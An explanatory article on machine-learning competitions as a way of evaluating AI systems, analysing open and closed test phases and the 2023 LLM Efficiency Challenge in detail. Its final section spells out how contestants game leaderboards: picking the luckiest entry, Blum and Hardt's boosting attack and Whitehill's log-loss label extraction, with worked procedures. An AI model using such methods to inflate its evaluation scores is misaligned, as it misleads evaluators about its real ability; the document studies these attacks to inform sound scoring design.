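# Machine-learning competitions as a way of evaluating AI systems: open and closed test phases

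## What a machine-learning competition is

In a machine-learning competition, organisers set one task, many independent teams build software to solve it, and the organisers rank the results by a single scoring rule after a common deadline. Companies run these competitions to improve a product or recruit staff, and universities and research conferences run them to compare methods. Since 2023, organisers have also built competitions around large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and people now use the results as evidence of what AI systems can do.

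In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The program is called a *model*, and the examples are its *training data*. For a spam filter, the training data are emails that somebody has marked as spam or harmless. A model could do well on those emails by storing them, so developers judge it on other emails, the *test data*. Test data that the developers cannot access are called a *held-out test set*. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by present and former staff of the competition platform Kaggle, sets out the usual condition for such a test, which is that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Patterns in the training data then also appear in the test data, and the test score is a reasonable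 estimate of how the model will do on future cases from that source.

A *benchmark* is a standing test for comparing models under the same conditions. Most are *static benchmarks*, fixed and published sets of test tasks that anyone can run at any time. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a well-known example.

Developers train a *large language model* on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict how a text continues. The finished model can answer questions, write programs or summarise articles. Few could pay for that training, so competitors usually start from a model that somebody else has released and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They may not know which texts the model was originally trained on, and a published test could be among them. Researchers call the presence of test material in the training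 text *contamination*. It is one form of *leakage*, the general name for any way an entry can use information about the answers that it should not have.

Sculley and colleagues require a competition to have an objective function that ranks the solutions, a time limit, and independent teams working in parallel. The time limit matters because it means that all teams get the task at about the same time, whereas anyone can run a static benchmark years after its publication, when its questions have spread across the internet. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*, use "competition" only for contests with a jury and call a contest with a scoring metric a "challenge", though they concede that product names such as "Kaggle Competitions" don't follow this rule. Other writers treat the two words as synonyms. Here, "competition" always means a contest with a fixed scoring rule.

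### From download to final rank

Most organisers run their contests on a third-party platform. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens count 317 of 367 contests in 2023 on such platforms, of which Kaggle has by far the largest community. According to Google's guide for organisers, before a Kaggle contest opens, the host chooses the metric, uploads a file with the correct answers, and decides what share of its rows will count for the ranking during the contest and what share for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on leaderboard design, reports that Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest used 3,600 of its 12,000 test samples for the ranking during the contest and the other 8,400 for the final one.

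A team that joins such a contest downloads the training data with the answers and the test data without them. It builds a model and uploads a file with the model's prediction for every test sample. This file is the team's *entry*. In some contests, the entry is a trained model or a program instead. Kaggle's server compares the predictions with the correct answers and computes two scores, each from a different group of test samples. It immediately posts one score on the *public leaderboard*, the ranking that everybody can see during the contest, and stores the other. The two groups are shuffled together in the download, so the team should not know which predictions count towards which score.

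The team can now change its model and upload again. Organisers usually limit the number of uploads, because a team could otherwise work out the hidden answers by trial and error. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, add that the rules must forbid extra accounts and secret coordination between teams, since teams could use either to get around the limit.

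At the deadline the platform publishes the stored scores as the *private leaderboard*, which determines the winners. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) points out that a team that led the public ranking for a month can end up far down the private one, or even last. According to Packt's handbook for competitors, the private ranking is provisional until Kaggle's staff have checked that contestants followed the rules, and they sometimes disqualify a few. Many teams then explain their methods on the contest's forum.

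Other platforms separate the two rankings by time. *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024) describes a contest in which teams could submit five sets of predictions a day for a month, and the organisers scored these against 20 percent of the answers. Over the next two weeks, each team could make three submissions in total, which the organisers scored against all the answers. The final score therefore included the 20 percent on which teams had been getting daily feedback.

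### Handing in predictions or handing in code

When a contest asks only for predictions, scoring takes little computation because the server just compares them with the correct answers. But the teams have the test inputs and can study them for oddities or even label some by hand. The organisers also never see the program that supposedly made the predictions.

In a *code competition*, teams submit a program, and the organisers run it on test data that the teams can't see, usually without internet access. On Kaggle, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, contestants get a few sample test cases, and the platform swaps in the real test set when the program runs. Running the code also lets organisers limit the computing power an entry may use. In *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a current contest in designing algorithms for planning and scheduling problems, the main track gives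 each program two virtual processors, four gigabytes of memory and no network access. Stolovitzky and colleagues add that owners of confidential data, such as medical records, don't have to hand them out, and that other people can reproduce the results more easily. But the organisers have to pay for the computing and get strangers' software to run.

### Two meanings of "open" and "closed"

Competition papers often speak of an open and a closed stage, and they use the words for two different arrangements.

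In one arrangement, "open" and "closed" describe the tasks. The NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge, a contest at a large machine-learning conference, asked teams to fine-tune a language model within 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Its organisers report in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) that they published one group of test tasks at the start and kept another secret until submissions closed. Teams could practise on the open tasks as much as they liked but had to guess what the closed ones would be.

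In the other arrangement, "open" and "closed" refer to feedback. Stolovitzky and colleagues use "open phase", "feedback phase" and "development phase" interchangeably for the period in which teams improve their methods with the help of a leaderboard. During that period the organisers publish scores but not answers. Kaggle's public leaderboard is open only in this sense. Its answers stay as secret as those for the private leaderboard, and the test samples for both normally come from the same pool.

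In the *open phase*, teams know the test tasks or see their scores while they can still change their entries. In the *closed phase*, organisers score final entries on tasks or data that the teams have not seen, and the teams get no feedback. On Kaggle the two phases overlap in time, because the server computes the private score at every upload but withholds it, so the phases differ in what information teams have. In a prediction contest there, teams do hold the private test inputs, but they don't have the answers or know which inputs are private, so "not seen" applies only loosely.

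Some contests combine the arrangements. *The FrontierOR Challenge* releases sixty problems in four weekly rounds and then, in February 2027, gives its finalists problems from outside the published set. The ARC Prize (2025), a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, showed live scores on a "semi-private" set and computed the prize scores once, on a private set, after entries closed.

The distinction matters most when an entry does worse in the closed phase than in the open one. On Kaggle, if the platform has split one pool of test samples at random, an entry that was not tuned to the public scores should do about equally well on both parts, apart from luck. A team that tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the highest public score has selected partly for quality and partly for luck on those particular samples, and the luck does not carry over to the private ones. This is *adaptive overfitting*,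 which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues define in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* as overfitting that comes from reusing a test set. A 2014 Kaggle contest using Higgs boson data from particle physics provided a clear example. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one, after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score.

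This reading depends on the random split. In forecasting contests, Kaggle splits the test data by time, and conditions may change between the two periods. In the M5 contest, teams predicted daily sales of Walmart products. According to Bönisch and Losaria, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05, which suited the public period, because they expected sales to rise in June as they had in earlier years. June 2016 did not follow that pattern. Some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, and others that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 places or more. Both tuning to the leaderboard and an unusual June contributed to the drop, and their shares cannot be determined from the scores alone.

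When the closed phase consists of different tasks, a drop in score is even harder to interpret. Suppose a fine-tuned model does well on published arithmetic problems and badly on a secret summarising task. Its makers may have fitted it to the quirks of the published problems, or it may equally have become better at arithmetic in general and never have been good at summarising. Saroufim and colleagues faced this ambiguity. Scores in their two stages agreed poorly, and they concluded that either the entries had overfitted to the open tasks or the two groups of tasks had tested different skills. One way to tell these explanations apart is to test the model on new problems of the published kind. If it also does badly on new arithmetic problems, it has overfitted. Saroufim and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and found overfitting.

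The Kaggle arrangement shows fairly clearly whether a score holds up on more data of the same kind, but that is a narrow question. Most people want to know how a general-purpose model handles something new. Unseen tasks help test this, though a poor result on them has more than one possible cause.

### A short history

Competitions with shared training data, a common task and a referee who holds a hidden test set are older than the web. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, adopted this approach for machine translation in 1986, according to Stolovitzky and colleagues. Yearly contests followed in the 1990s, including the KDD Cup, whose first task, in 1997, was to predict who would give to a charity. In *KDD-97 Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Tools Competition*, Parsa (1997) invited software vendors as well as academics to enter and offered them anonymity. According to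 KDD-97's *Knowledge Discovery Cup (KDD-CUP-97)* (1997), entrants had about four weeks with the data, and the contest was not intended to rank them.

The Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2009 made the format famous. The film-rental company offered a million dollars for improving its predictions of customers' ratings by 10 percent, and over 40,000 teams registered. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an account from Caltech, describes how teams could upload predictions once a day, and how Netflix published their scores on one random part of the test data and kept the scores on the rest secret. Kaggle, which launched in April 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017, adopted the leaderboard and the upload limits in much the same form, according to teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh.

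The ImageNet challenge, a landmark academic contest, ran from 2010 to 2017 and asked for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up (Culliton, Tu and colleagues, *Industry competitions*). By 2014 nearly all entries used the same family of methods as AlexNet, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and so did a growing part of the industry.

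Contests for language models came next, with the LLM Efficiency Challenge in 2023 and then the AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes. Mathematicians write new problems for the Olympiad prizes so that no model can have been trained on them. By 2026, *The FrontierOR Challenge* was asking finalists in its main track for both their algorithms and the source code of the AI agent framework that had produced them.

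Organisers of all these contests have had to decide how much to show the teams. Feedback helps teams improve their entries, but it also lets them tune those entries to the test. Secret tasks guard better against this, but somebody has to write them, keep them secret and replace them once they are known. What can organisers learn about an AI system from each phase, and what are the drawbacks of each?

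## A two-stage competition in detail: the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge

The LLM Efficiency Challenge scored entries on published tasks and then on secret ones, and several teams have described how they prepared, so it is a good case for studying what can be learned from each phase. The organisers concluded that the top entries had overfitted to the published tasks. They may be right, but their figures come from a small and heavily selected group of entries, and other explanations fit the results about as well.

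### The task

In the LLM Efficiency Challenge, which ran from 25 July to 25 October 2023, teams tried to produce the best all-round language model with one day's training on one graphics card. Each team had to start from a *base model* on an approved list. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, so it often answers questions clumsily. Teams could fine-tune the model on either an Nvidia 4090, a card sold mainly to gamers, or an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, a data-centre card. Each card had its own track and ranking. The training data had to be publicly available and could not include anything written by ChatGPT.

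Memory was a tight constraint. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with 70 billion of them needs about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Teams used two techniques to reduce the memory needed. *Quantisation* stores each parameter in fewer bits, and *LoRA* keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes using both to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single A100, training about 17 million parameters, or 0.02 percent of the total.

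According to the starter kit of the LLM Efficiency Challenge, each team entered a program by supplying a file of build instructions, which the organisers used to build a small server that answered questions. Saroufim and colleagues count 182 registered teams and 225 submissions, many of which would not run until the organisers repaired them.

### What the teams knew about the tests

The organisers ran the tests with HELM, a Stanford framework that puts many benchmarks, which it calls *scenarios*, through the same software. For the open phase they drew 600 questions from six published scenarios. Yang and Saroufim, in *LLM efficiency challenge*, name them:

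- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception
- BBQ, a test for social bias
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- CNN/DailyMail, news articles to summarise
- BIG-bench, a large mixed collection

The closed phase had 5,000 questions. Saroufim and colleagues say these came from five scenarios, while the slides by Yang and Saroufim list four: ETHICS (moral judgements), MATH (competition mathematics), SAMSum (chat conversations to summarise) and corr2cause (deciding whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Besides accuracy, HELM measured robustness, by adding errors such as misspellings to the questions, and fairness, by changing details such as names. It also checked the model's summaries for racial and gender bias.

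Teams could practise on the open scenarios at home or send an entry to a scoring bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot completed more than 700 evaluations. Mozilla.ai, a co-sponsor that helped check the entries, reports in *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge* that the bot took at most three submissions a day. It adds that the organisers accepted training on HELM data because the closed phase used a new dataset that had never been public.

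That last claim seems to conflict with the list of closed tasks, since all four are public benchmarks. The organisers kept their choice of benchmarks secret, though they hinted in the rules that the hidden tasks would involve multiple-choice logical reasoning and conversational chat. Some teams trained on one of the hidden benchmarks by accident. Schuurmans and Ginn list MATH among their training sets in *LLM Fine-tuning Challenge at NeurIPS*. Another entrant published *Datasets*, an annotated list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which notes that MATH "turned out to be one of the holdout tasks" and that one of the listed collections contained its training problems. The entrant gives this as one reason for the high scores on both MATH and GSM8K. The closed phase therefore partly tested such teams on a kind of problem their models had already seen in training.

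### How the scoring worked

For each scenario, the organisers computed a *mean win rate*, which is how often an entry beat the other entries, averaged over the scenario's metrics. An entry that beats seven of nine rivals on a metric has a win rate of 0.78 on it. They then combined the scenarios by a geometric mean, multiplying the n win rates together and taking the nth root:

score = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

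A single bad result lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, an entry with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.43, the cube root of their product, 0.081. An entry with 0.6 in all three scenarios scores 0.6 and easily beats it, though an ordinary average would put the second entry behind, at 0.60 against 0.63. The first entry would gain most by improving in its weak scenario. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 there would raise its score by 26 percent, while going from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 in one of the others would add under 4 percent.

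The final score gave one third of the weight to the open phase and two thirds to the closed phase. Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024), in *Birbal*, a paper named after their winning model, give the results for the top three teams in the 4090 track:

| Place | Base model | Open score | Closed score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Birbal) | Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Qwen-14B | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
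| 3 | Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. The runner-up was clearly ahead on the open tasks but came last of the three on the closed ones. By these figures, Birbal would have lost first place only if the open phase had counted for more than about 72 percent of the final score.

Win rates are relative, so they are easy to overinterpret. Jindal and colleagues say that Birbal outperformed the second-best model by 35 percent, but this compares win rates of 0.58 and 0.42, not numbers of correct answers. On MMLU, the runner-up answered 69 percent of questions correctly and Birbal 63 percent. Because many entries had similar scores, that six-point gap produced win rates of 0.87 for the runner-up and 0.42 for Birbal. An entry's win rate also depends on its rivals. Birbal had an open score of 0.64 against the whole field and 0.52 in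 the final evaluation, where the opposition was stronger and the questions had also changed.

### The results

The organisers' main finding was the correlation between open and closed scores, which Saroufim and colleagues report as −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a straight line, while one near 0 means that the open score barely helps predict the closed one.

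They also report that some entries did about as badly as guessing on some of the closed tasks, and that the winners had not led the open phase. Jindal and colleagues confirm this for their own model, which was 20th in the open phase and first in the closed one. The top-ranked model performed best in only one of the eight scenarios, so a different choice of scenarios could easily have produced a different winner. It could still rank first because a geometric mean rewards an entry that does well in every scenario, even if it is not the best in any.

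The organisers also compared the closed scores with a full evaluation that covered both groups of tasks, and found correlations of 0.85 in the 4090 track but only 0.2 in the A100 track. Much of this agreement should be automatic, because the closed tasks are part of the full evaluation. If the full score is the weighted total and the two phases have a similar spread of scores, this overlap alone gives a correlation of about 0.9 in both tracks. The 4090 figure is close to that, so we can learn little about the models from it. The A100 figure is far lower, and overfitting to the open tasks does not explain why. Noisy or missing measurements seem more likely.

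Park and colleagues came 7th of 33 teams in the open phase of that track and 11th of 17 in the closed phase. They report that a few closed-phase metrics unexpectedly came back as "NULL", with no value, and blame these for the lower rank. Only the top half of the field went through, so the team fell from 7th to 11th among the same 17 teams, a smaller drop than the two fractions suggest. Because some metrics were missing, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the model.

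### How the winners chose their data

According to Saroufim and colleagues, the top teams used standard open-source software and spent their effort on settings and on choosing data. None of them invented a new training method. The two winning teams differed in how much they drew on the open tasks.

In the 4090 track, Jindal and colleagues expected the hidden tasks to count heavily, so they decided to use as little data from HELM as possible. Their main source was Natural Instructions, a public collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. They removed tasks that were not in English and types of task they thought a language model could already do, such as tagging parts of speech, which left 463. They sorted these into tasks with one exact answer and tasks that call for free text, then ran the untuned Mistral-7B on all of them to see where it was weak.

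They used the results to decide how many examples to take from each task. They dropped exact-answer tasks on which the model did so badly that a day's training seemed unlikely to help, and took more examples from the remaining tasks with lower accuracy. For free-text tasks, they scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and took 40 percent of the examples in the lowest score band and 10 percent of those in the other bands. This gave 50,000 examples of each type. About 100,000 more examples came from other collections. Half of these were mathematics problems, and about 30,000 came from the training sets of HELM benchmarks.

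The team also prepared larger versions with 400,000 and 700,000 examples. Training on each set had to fit into 24 hours, so the model went through the smallest set three times, the middle one twice and the largest once. Only the entry trained on the smallest set got through the open phase.

The A100 track went to a team from the Chinese data company 百分点科技 (Percent Technology), whose slides show a different approach. Its final training mix for Qwen-14B included examples from five of the six open benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-bench, CNN/DailyMail, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The team added general collections of instructions and conversations, including ten copies of LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written examples. It built the mix in five versions, checking at each step which benchmark scores had changed. One early version would have taken 30 hours to train. The slides give the final size as 24,000 examples,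 but Xebia's *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs*, by an entrant who attended the winners' workshop, gives it as 247,000, so one figure probably has a digit missing or added.

The runner-up in the A100 track went further by training on examples from all the open tasks and adding the kinds of distortion that HELM uses to measure robustness and fairness (Agarwal, Shet and colleagues, *Learnings from Efficiency Challenge*). The entry contained several fine-tuned models. It searched each question for text patterns that indicated whether the question called for knowledge or reasoning, then passed the question to a suitable model (Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, *Submission for the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*). On the open tasks, the team's best entry scored 0.90 on TruthfulQA and a perfect 1.00 on BBQ, compared with 0.60 and 0.82 for the untuned Mistral.

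The teams also seem to have understood the rules differently. Jindal and colleagues left MMLU out of their training data because they believed the contest did not allow it, while both leading A100 teams trained on it. MMLU was one of Birbal's weaker scenarios, so this stricter reading of the rules may partly explain Birbal's low rank in the open phase.

### Did the entries overfit?

According to the abstract of the organisers' paper, the top models showed "significant overfitting on benchmark datasets". The analysis in the body of the paper is more cautious and allows for the other explanation, that the two groups of tasks measured different skills.

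Schuurmans and Ginn's entry shows evidence of fitting to the open scores. After a poor result on the bias metrics, they raised the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word, from 0.3 to 0.7. Less likely words, including words for under-represented groups, then came up more often. Their bias win rate rose from 0.42 to 0.58 and they climbed from 14th to 11th on the public leaderboard with the same trained model. They call this a quick fix and not a sustainable solution.

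The A100 track results, however, don't fit the simplest overfitting explanation, that training on the open benchmarks ruins a model for other tasks. The two teams that most plainly trained on those benchmarks finished first and second, even though two thirds of the score came from the closed phase. Agarwal and colleagues also found that training on one task could help with another. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on BBQ alone raised its TruthfulQA score from 0.30 to 0.46, while fine-tuning it on TruthfulQA itself raised the score only to 0.34. Both are multiple-choice tests, so the model may mainly have learned how to answer in that format.

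The entries that did no better than guessing are weaker evidence than they seem, because the untuned model may have been guessing as well. Jindal and colleagues tested the untuned Mistral-7B alongside their own versions, which makes it possible to check. The table gives the share of correct answers on some of the tasks:

| Task | Phase | Untuned Mistral-7B | Birbal (200,000 examples) | Variant with 700,000 |
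|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | open | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | open | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | open | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| BBQ | open | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| corr2cause | closed | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| MATH | closed | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ETHICS (common sense) | closed | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| ETHICS (virtue) | closed | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Corr2cause consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores about 0.5, and the untuned Mistral model scored about the same. The second- and third-placed teams scored 0.47 and 0.50. The third-placed team had started from the same Mistral model, so its fine-tuning neither removed nor added any ability on this task. The result on the common-sense part of ETHICS looks more like damage, since Birbal scored ten points below the untuned model, but the untuned model was again no better than chance.

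Birbal gained more on several closed tasks than on any open one, the opposite of what overfitting to the open tasks would produce. But Birbal is only one entry, and the winner, so its results are weak evidence about the entries whose scores collapsed.

Speed is another possible cause, unrelated to either explanation. The organisers allowed 300 minutes for the 600 open questions and 600 minutes for the 5,000 closed ones, or 30 seconds per question in the open phase and about seven in the closed phase. Unanswered questions scored zero. A model that needed 15 seconds per question would have finished the open test with time to spare but left more than half of the closed one blank. Saroufim and colleagues say that about 30 percent of submissions ran out of time but that all the top models finished, so speed could explain some of the collapses lower in the ranking but not the order at the top.

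### Who advanced, and why it matters

The accounts disagree about who took part in the closed phase. Saroufim and colleagues write that the top ten teams in each track advanced from the first round to the second. According to Jindal and colleagues, 30 of 57 submissions in the 4090 track passed a threshold on the open tasks. The organisers then used the hidden tasks to narrow these to ten teams, reproduced those teams' training, and ranked them in a final evaluation. Park and colleagues say that the top half of the A100 teams went through to the secret tasks. The last two accounts are compatible, and the second round that Saroufim and colleagues describe may simply be the reproduction stage. One winner was 20th after the open phase, which is hard to reconcile with only the top ten teams advancing from it, unless a few teams had made most of the nineteen submissions ranked higher.

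On every account, only entries that had done well on the open tasks took the closed test, and this weakens a correlation even when nobody has overfitted. Suppose that a university admits only applicants with high entrance marks. Among its students, the marks will predict later grades rather poorly, because everyone's marks are similar and other differences take over. Had the university admitted everybody, the link would look much stronger. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If r is the correlation in the whole field, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of open scores among the selected entries divided by the spread in the whole field, the correlation among the selected entries is

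r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter around it. If r is 0.6 and selection reduces the spread to 40 percent of its original value, the numerator is 0.24 and the denominator 0.835, so a correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.29. With a bell-shaped distribution of scores, the spread shrinks by roughly this much if only the top tenth advances. If the top half advances, as the two teams' accounts suggest, the spread falls to about 60 percent and the correlation to 0.41.

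Selection of this kind cannot turn a positive correlation into a negative one, but selection that also uses the closed scores can. If the correlations cover only the ten finalists, and the organisers chose these partly on their closed results, then an entry with a modest open score could have reached the final only by doing very well on the hidden tasks. Among the finalists, high scores in one phase would then tend to go with low scores in the other, whatever the correlation across all entries.

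The small number of entries is at least as serious a problem. The usual margin of error for a correlation r comes from Ronald Fisher's method, which converts r to arctanh r, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of entries, and converts back. With ten finalists, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 0.7, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. With all 17 A100 teams, the same correlation would have an interval from −0.33 to 0.61, so the 0.41 expected from a true correlation of 0.6 would still be well inside it.

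The 4090 result is a little more informative if it covers all 30 submissions that took the hidden test. The interval around −0.08 would then be about −0.43 to 0.29, which excludes 0.41. In that case, open scores were a poor guide to closed ones in that track, although the true interval would be wider if several submissions came from the same team. If the result covers only the ten finalists, the interval would reach 0.58, which is too wide to show whether open scores predicted closed ones.

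The data do not establish the abstract's claim that the top models had overfitted. Some entries probably had, since teams openly tuned to the public tasks, but the correlations cannot show how common this was, and the best-documented entries don't fit the pattern well. The results also come from 2023 models, most of them small enough to fine-tune on one GPU, and the winner of the 4090 track solved only 12 percent of the MATH problems. Current models are so much stronger that these results are no guide to how well their scores on published tests carry over to secret ones.

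### A design that could tell the explanations apart

New questions for all six open tasks, like those other researchers later wrote for GSM8K, would have been the most useful addition. Entries that had overfitted would have done worse on these than on the published questions. The final evaluation used a fresh selection of questions, according to Jindal and colleagues, but it drew them from the same public datasets on which some teams had trained.

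Organizers should also run the untuned base models on both tests. Without those results, nobody can tell whether a poor score on the closed test means that fine-tuning did harm or just didn't help.

Some of the existing tasks also test similar skills. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, and CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum both test summarising. If scores agreed within these pairs but not between them, that would support the explanation that the tasks test different skills. In one comparison by Jindal and colleagues, their variant with 400,000 examples solved 61 percent of the GSM8K problems and Birbal solved 44 percent, but both solved 12 percent of MATH. The improvement on GSM8K did not carry over to MATH, though MATH may have been too hard for a model of this size to show a difference.

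To deal with range restriction, the organisers would have had to give the closed test to some rejected entries too, ideally a random sample. Jindal and colleagues did this afterwards for their own two rejected variants. They conclude that more training data helped on closed tasks, since the largest variant had the best result on 10 of 22 closed measures and Birbal on 8. But many of these measures overlap, and all three models had an average accuracy of 0.56 to 0.58 on the closed tasks. So the open phase had eliminated two entries that were roughly as good on the hidden tasks as the eventual winner. Testing ten randomly chosen rejects in each track would have given a much better idea of how often that happened, but it would have taken up to ten hours of computing per entry when the organisers were already short of hardware.

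## How leaderboards are gamed and how scoring can resist it

Organisers compute leaderboard scores from the hidden answers, so each published score reveals a little about those answers. Teams can use this information, sometimes unintentionally, to raise their public score without getting better at the task. In theory, this can add up to ten percentage points on a test of ordinary size, but the largest study of real contests found hardly any such gain. The size of the test set and whether teams benefit from a good public score explain much of this difference.

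### Picking the luckiest entry

Suppose that a team has 100 models, each of which would answer 80 percent of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 4,000 questions. The scores will scatter around 80 percent. The usual size of this scatter is the *standard error*. For a true accuracy p and n questions it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/4,000) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 percentage points. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the middle. The best-looking model will therefore score about 81.6 percent, and on new questions it will fall back to 80.

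Testing more models adds little to the overestimate, since even the best of 1,000 would appear only 2.0 points better than it is. The size of the test matters more. The best of 100 models would appear 4.1 points better than it is on 600 questions, as in the open phase of the LLM Efficiency Challenge, but only 0.3 points better on 100,000 questions.

These figures assume that the models' mistakes are unrelated, but a team's variants usually miss many of the same questions, and shared luck can't favour one variant over another. If the results of any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, the 1.6 points shrink to 0.8.

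### Combining scores into an answer key

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe a stronger method, the *boosting attack*, in *The Ladder*. It works on tests with yes-or-no answers, and the attacker needs no model and never has to look at the questions. In a slightly strengthened form, it goes like this:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and upload them all.
2. Note the scores, which will all be close to 50 percent, some a little above and some a little below.
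3. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, so that a sheet with 49.2 percent becomes one with 50.8.
4. For each question, give the answer that most of the sheets now give.

A random sheet's score has a standard error of 1/(2√n). After step 3 every sheet is at or above one half, on average by 0.80 standard errors, which is 0.40/√n. So each sheet has a probability of 1/2 + 0.40/√n of being right on any one question. Among k sheets, the correct answer gets on average 0.40·k/√n votes more than half, while the vote count scatters by √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives a lead of 0.80·√(k/n) standard deviations. The bell curve has a height of 0.40 at its centre, so the majority is right with a probability of about

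1/2 + 0.40 × 0.80 × √(k/n) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32·√(k/n)

With 400 uploads and 4,000 questions, the vote gains ten points, which brings the public score to 60 percent. The best single sheet would reach only about 52.3 percent. The vote does better because it adds up the small advantages of all the sheets. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which lowers the gain to about seven points.

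The attacker still gets 50 percent of the private questions right, because the public scores didn't depend on those questions and the majority vote on them is no better than guessing. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted toward the public leaderboard. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000, because every answer sheet covered the whole test.

### Reading labels off an exact score

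Some scoring rules reveal much more about the test answers per upload. Under *log-loss*, a team submits a probability for each possible answer, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, averaged over the test. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows how a team can choose the probabilities so that it can work out the correct answers from the score.

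His smallest example has two test cases, each belonging to class A, B or C. For the first case the attacker submits probabilities of about 0.135, 0.368 and 0.497, and for the second 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981. Each of the nine possible answer keys then produces a different score:

| | Second case is A | Second case is B | Second case is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First case is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
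| First case is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the leaderboard shows 3.00, the first case must be A and the second B. On a longer test, the attacker gives every other case a probability of one third for each class. Each of those cases has a loss of 1.10 whatever its true class, so the attacker can subtract these losses and work through the test in small batches.

Whitehill used leaderboard scores to work out the test labels in a 2017 Kaggle contest on images for cervical cancer screening. The contest's first stage had 512 test images in three classes and allowed five uploads a day. He recovered up to six labels per upload and had all 512 after fewer than 100 uploads. This gave him a perfect score and fourth place among 848 contestants, though he had never trained a model on the images.

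In the second stage, Kaggle added new images, which made up three quarters of the final test. Whitehill predicted a probability of one third for each class on these images and dropped to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 contestants, partly because the final score included the 512 images whose labels he had extracted. He recommends ranking teams only on test cases that never contributed to a score they could see. The Volvo contest's final score also included cases that had contributed to such a score.

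### Limits, rounding and the private leaderboard

At five uploads a day, a boosting attack with 400 answer sheets takes 80 days. The possible gain grows with the square root of the number of uploads, so a stricter limit reduces the gain less than proportionally. In a 90-day contest with 4,000 public questions, cutting the limit from five uploads a day to one would reduce the possible gain from 10.7 points to 4.8. Honest teams could then check only a fifth as many ideas on the leaderboard, although they can also test ideas on training data they have set aside.

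Rounding the scores is a weak defence. According to Blum and Hardt's analysis, the boosting attack works as long as the rounding error is no larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points. Coarser rounding would also hide most of the improvements that honest teams make week to week. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time of their analysis. Showing log-loss to three decimal places would have stopped Whitehill from inferring test labels in batches of six, but batches of three would still have worked. The attack would then have taken about 170 uploads instead of fewer than 100.

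A private leaderboard protects the final ranking against both attacks, provided that its test cases don't overlap with the public ones. It doesn't protect the public ranking, which may be all that a recruiter or journalist sees during the contest. It also makes feedback noisier for everyone. In Kaggle's Photo Quality contest, the standard error of the public score was about 1.8 times what it would have been on the full test.

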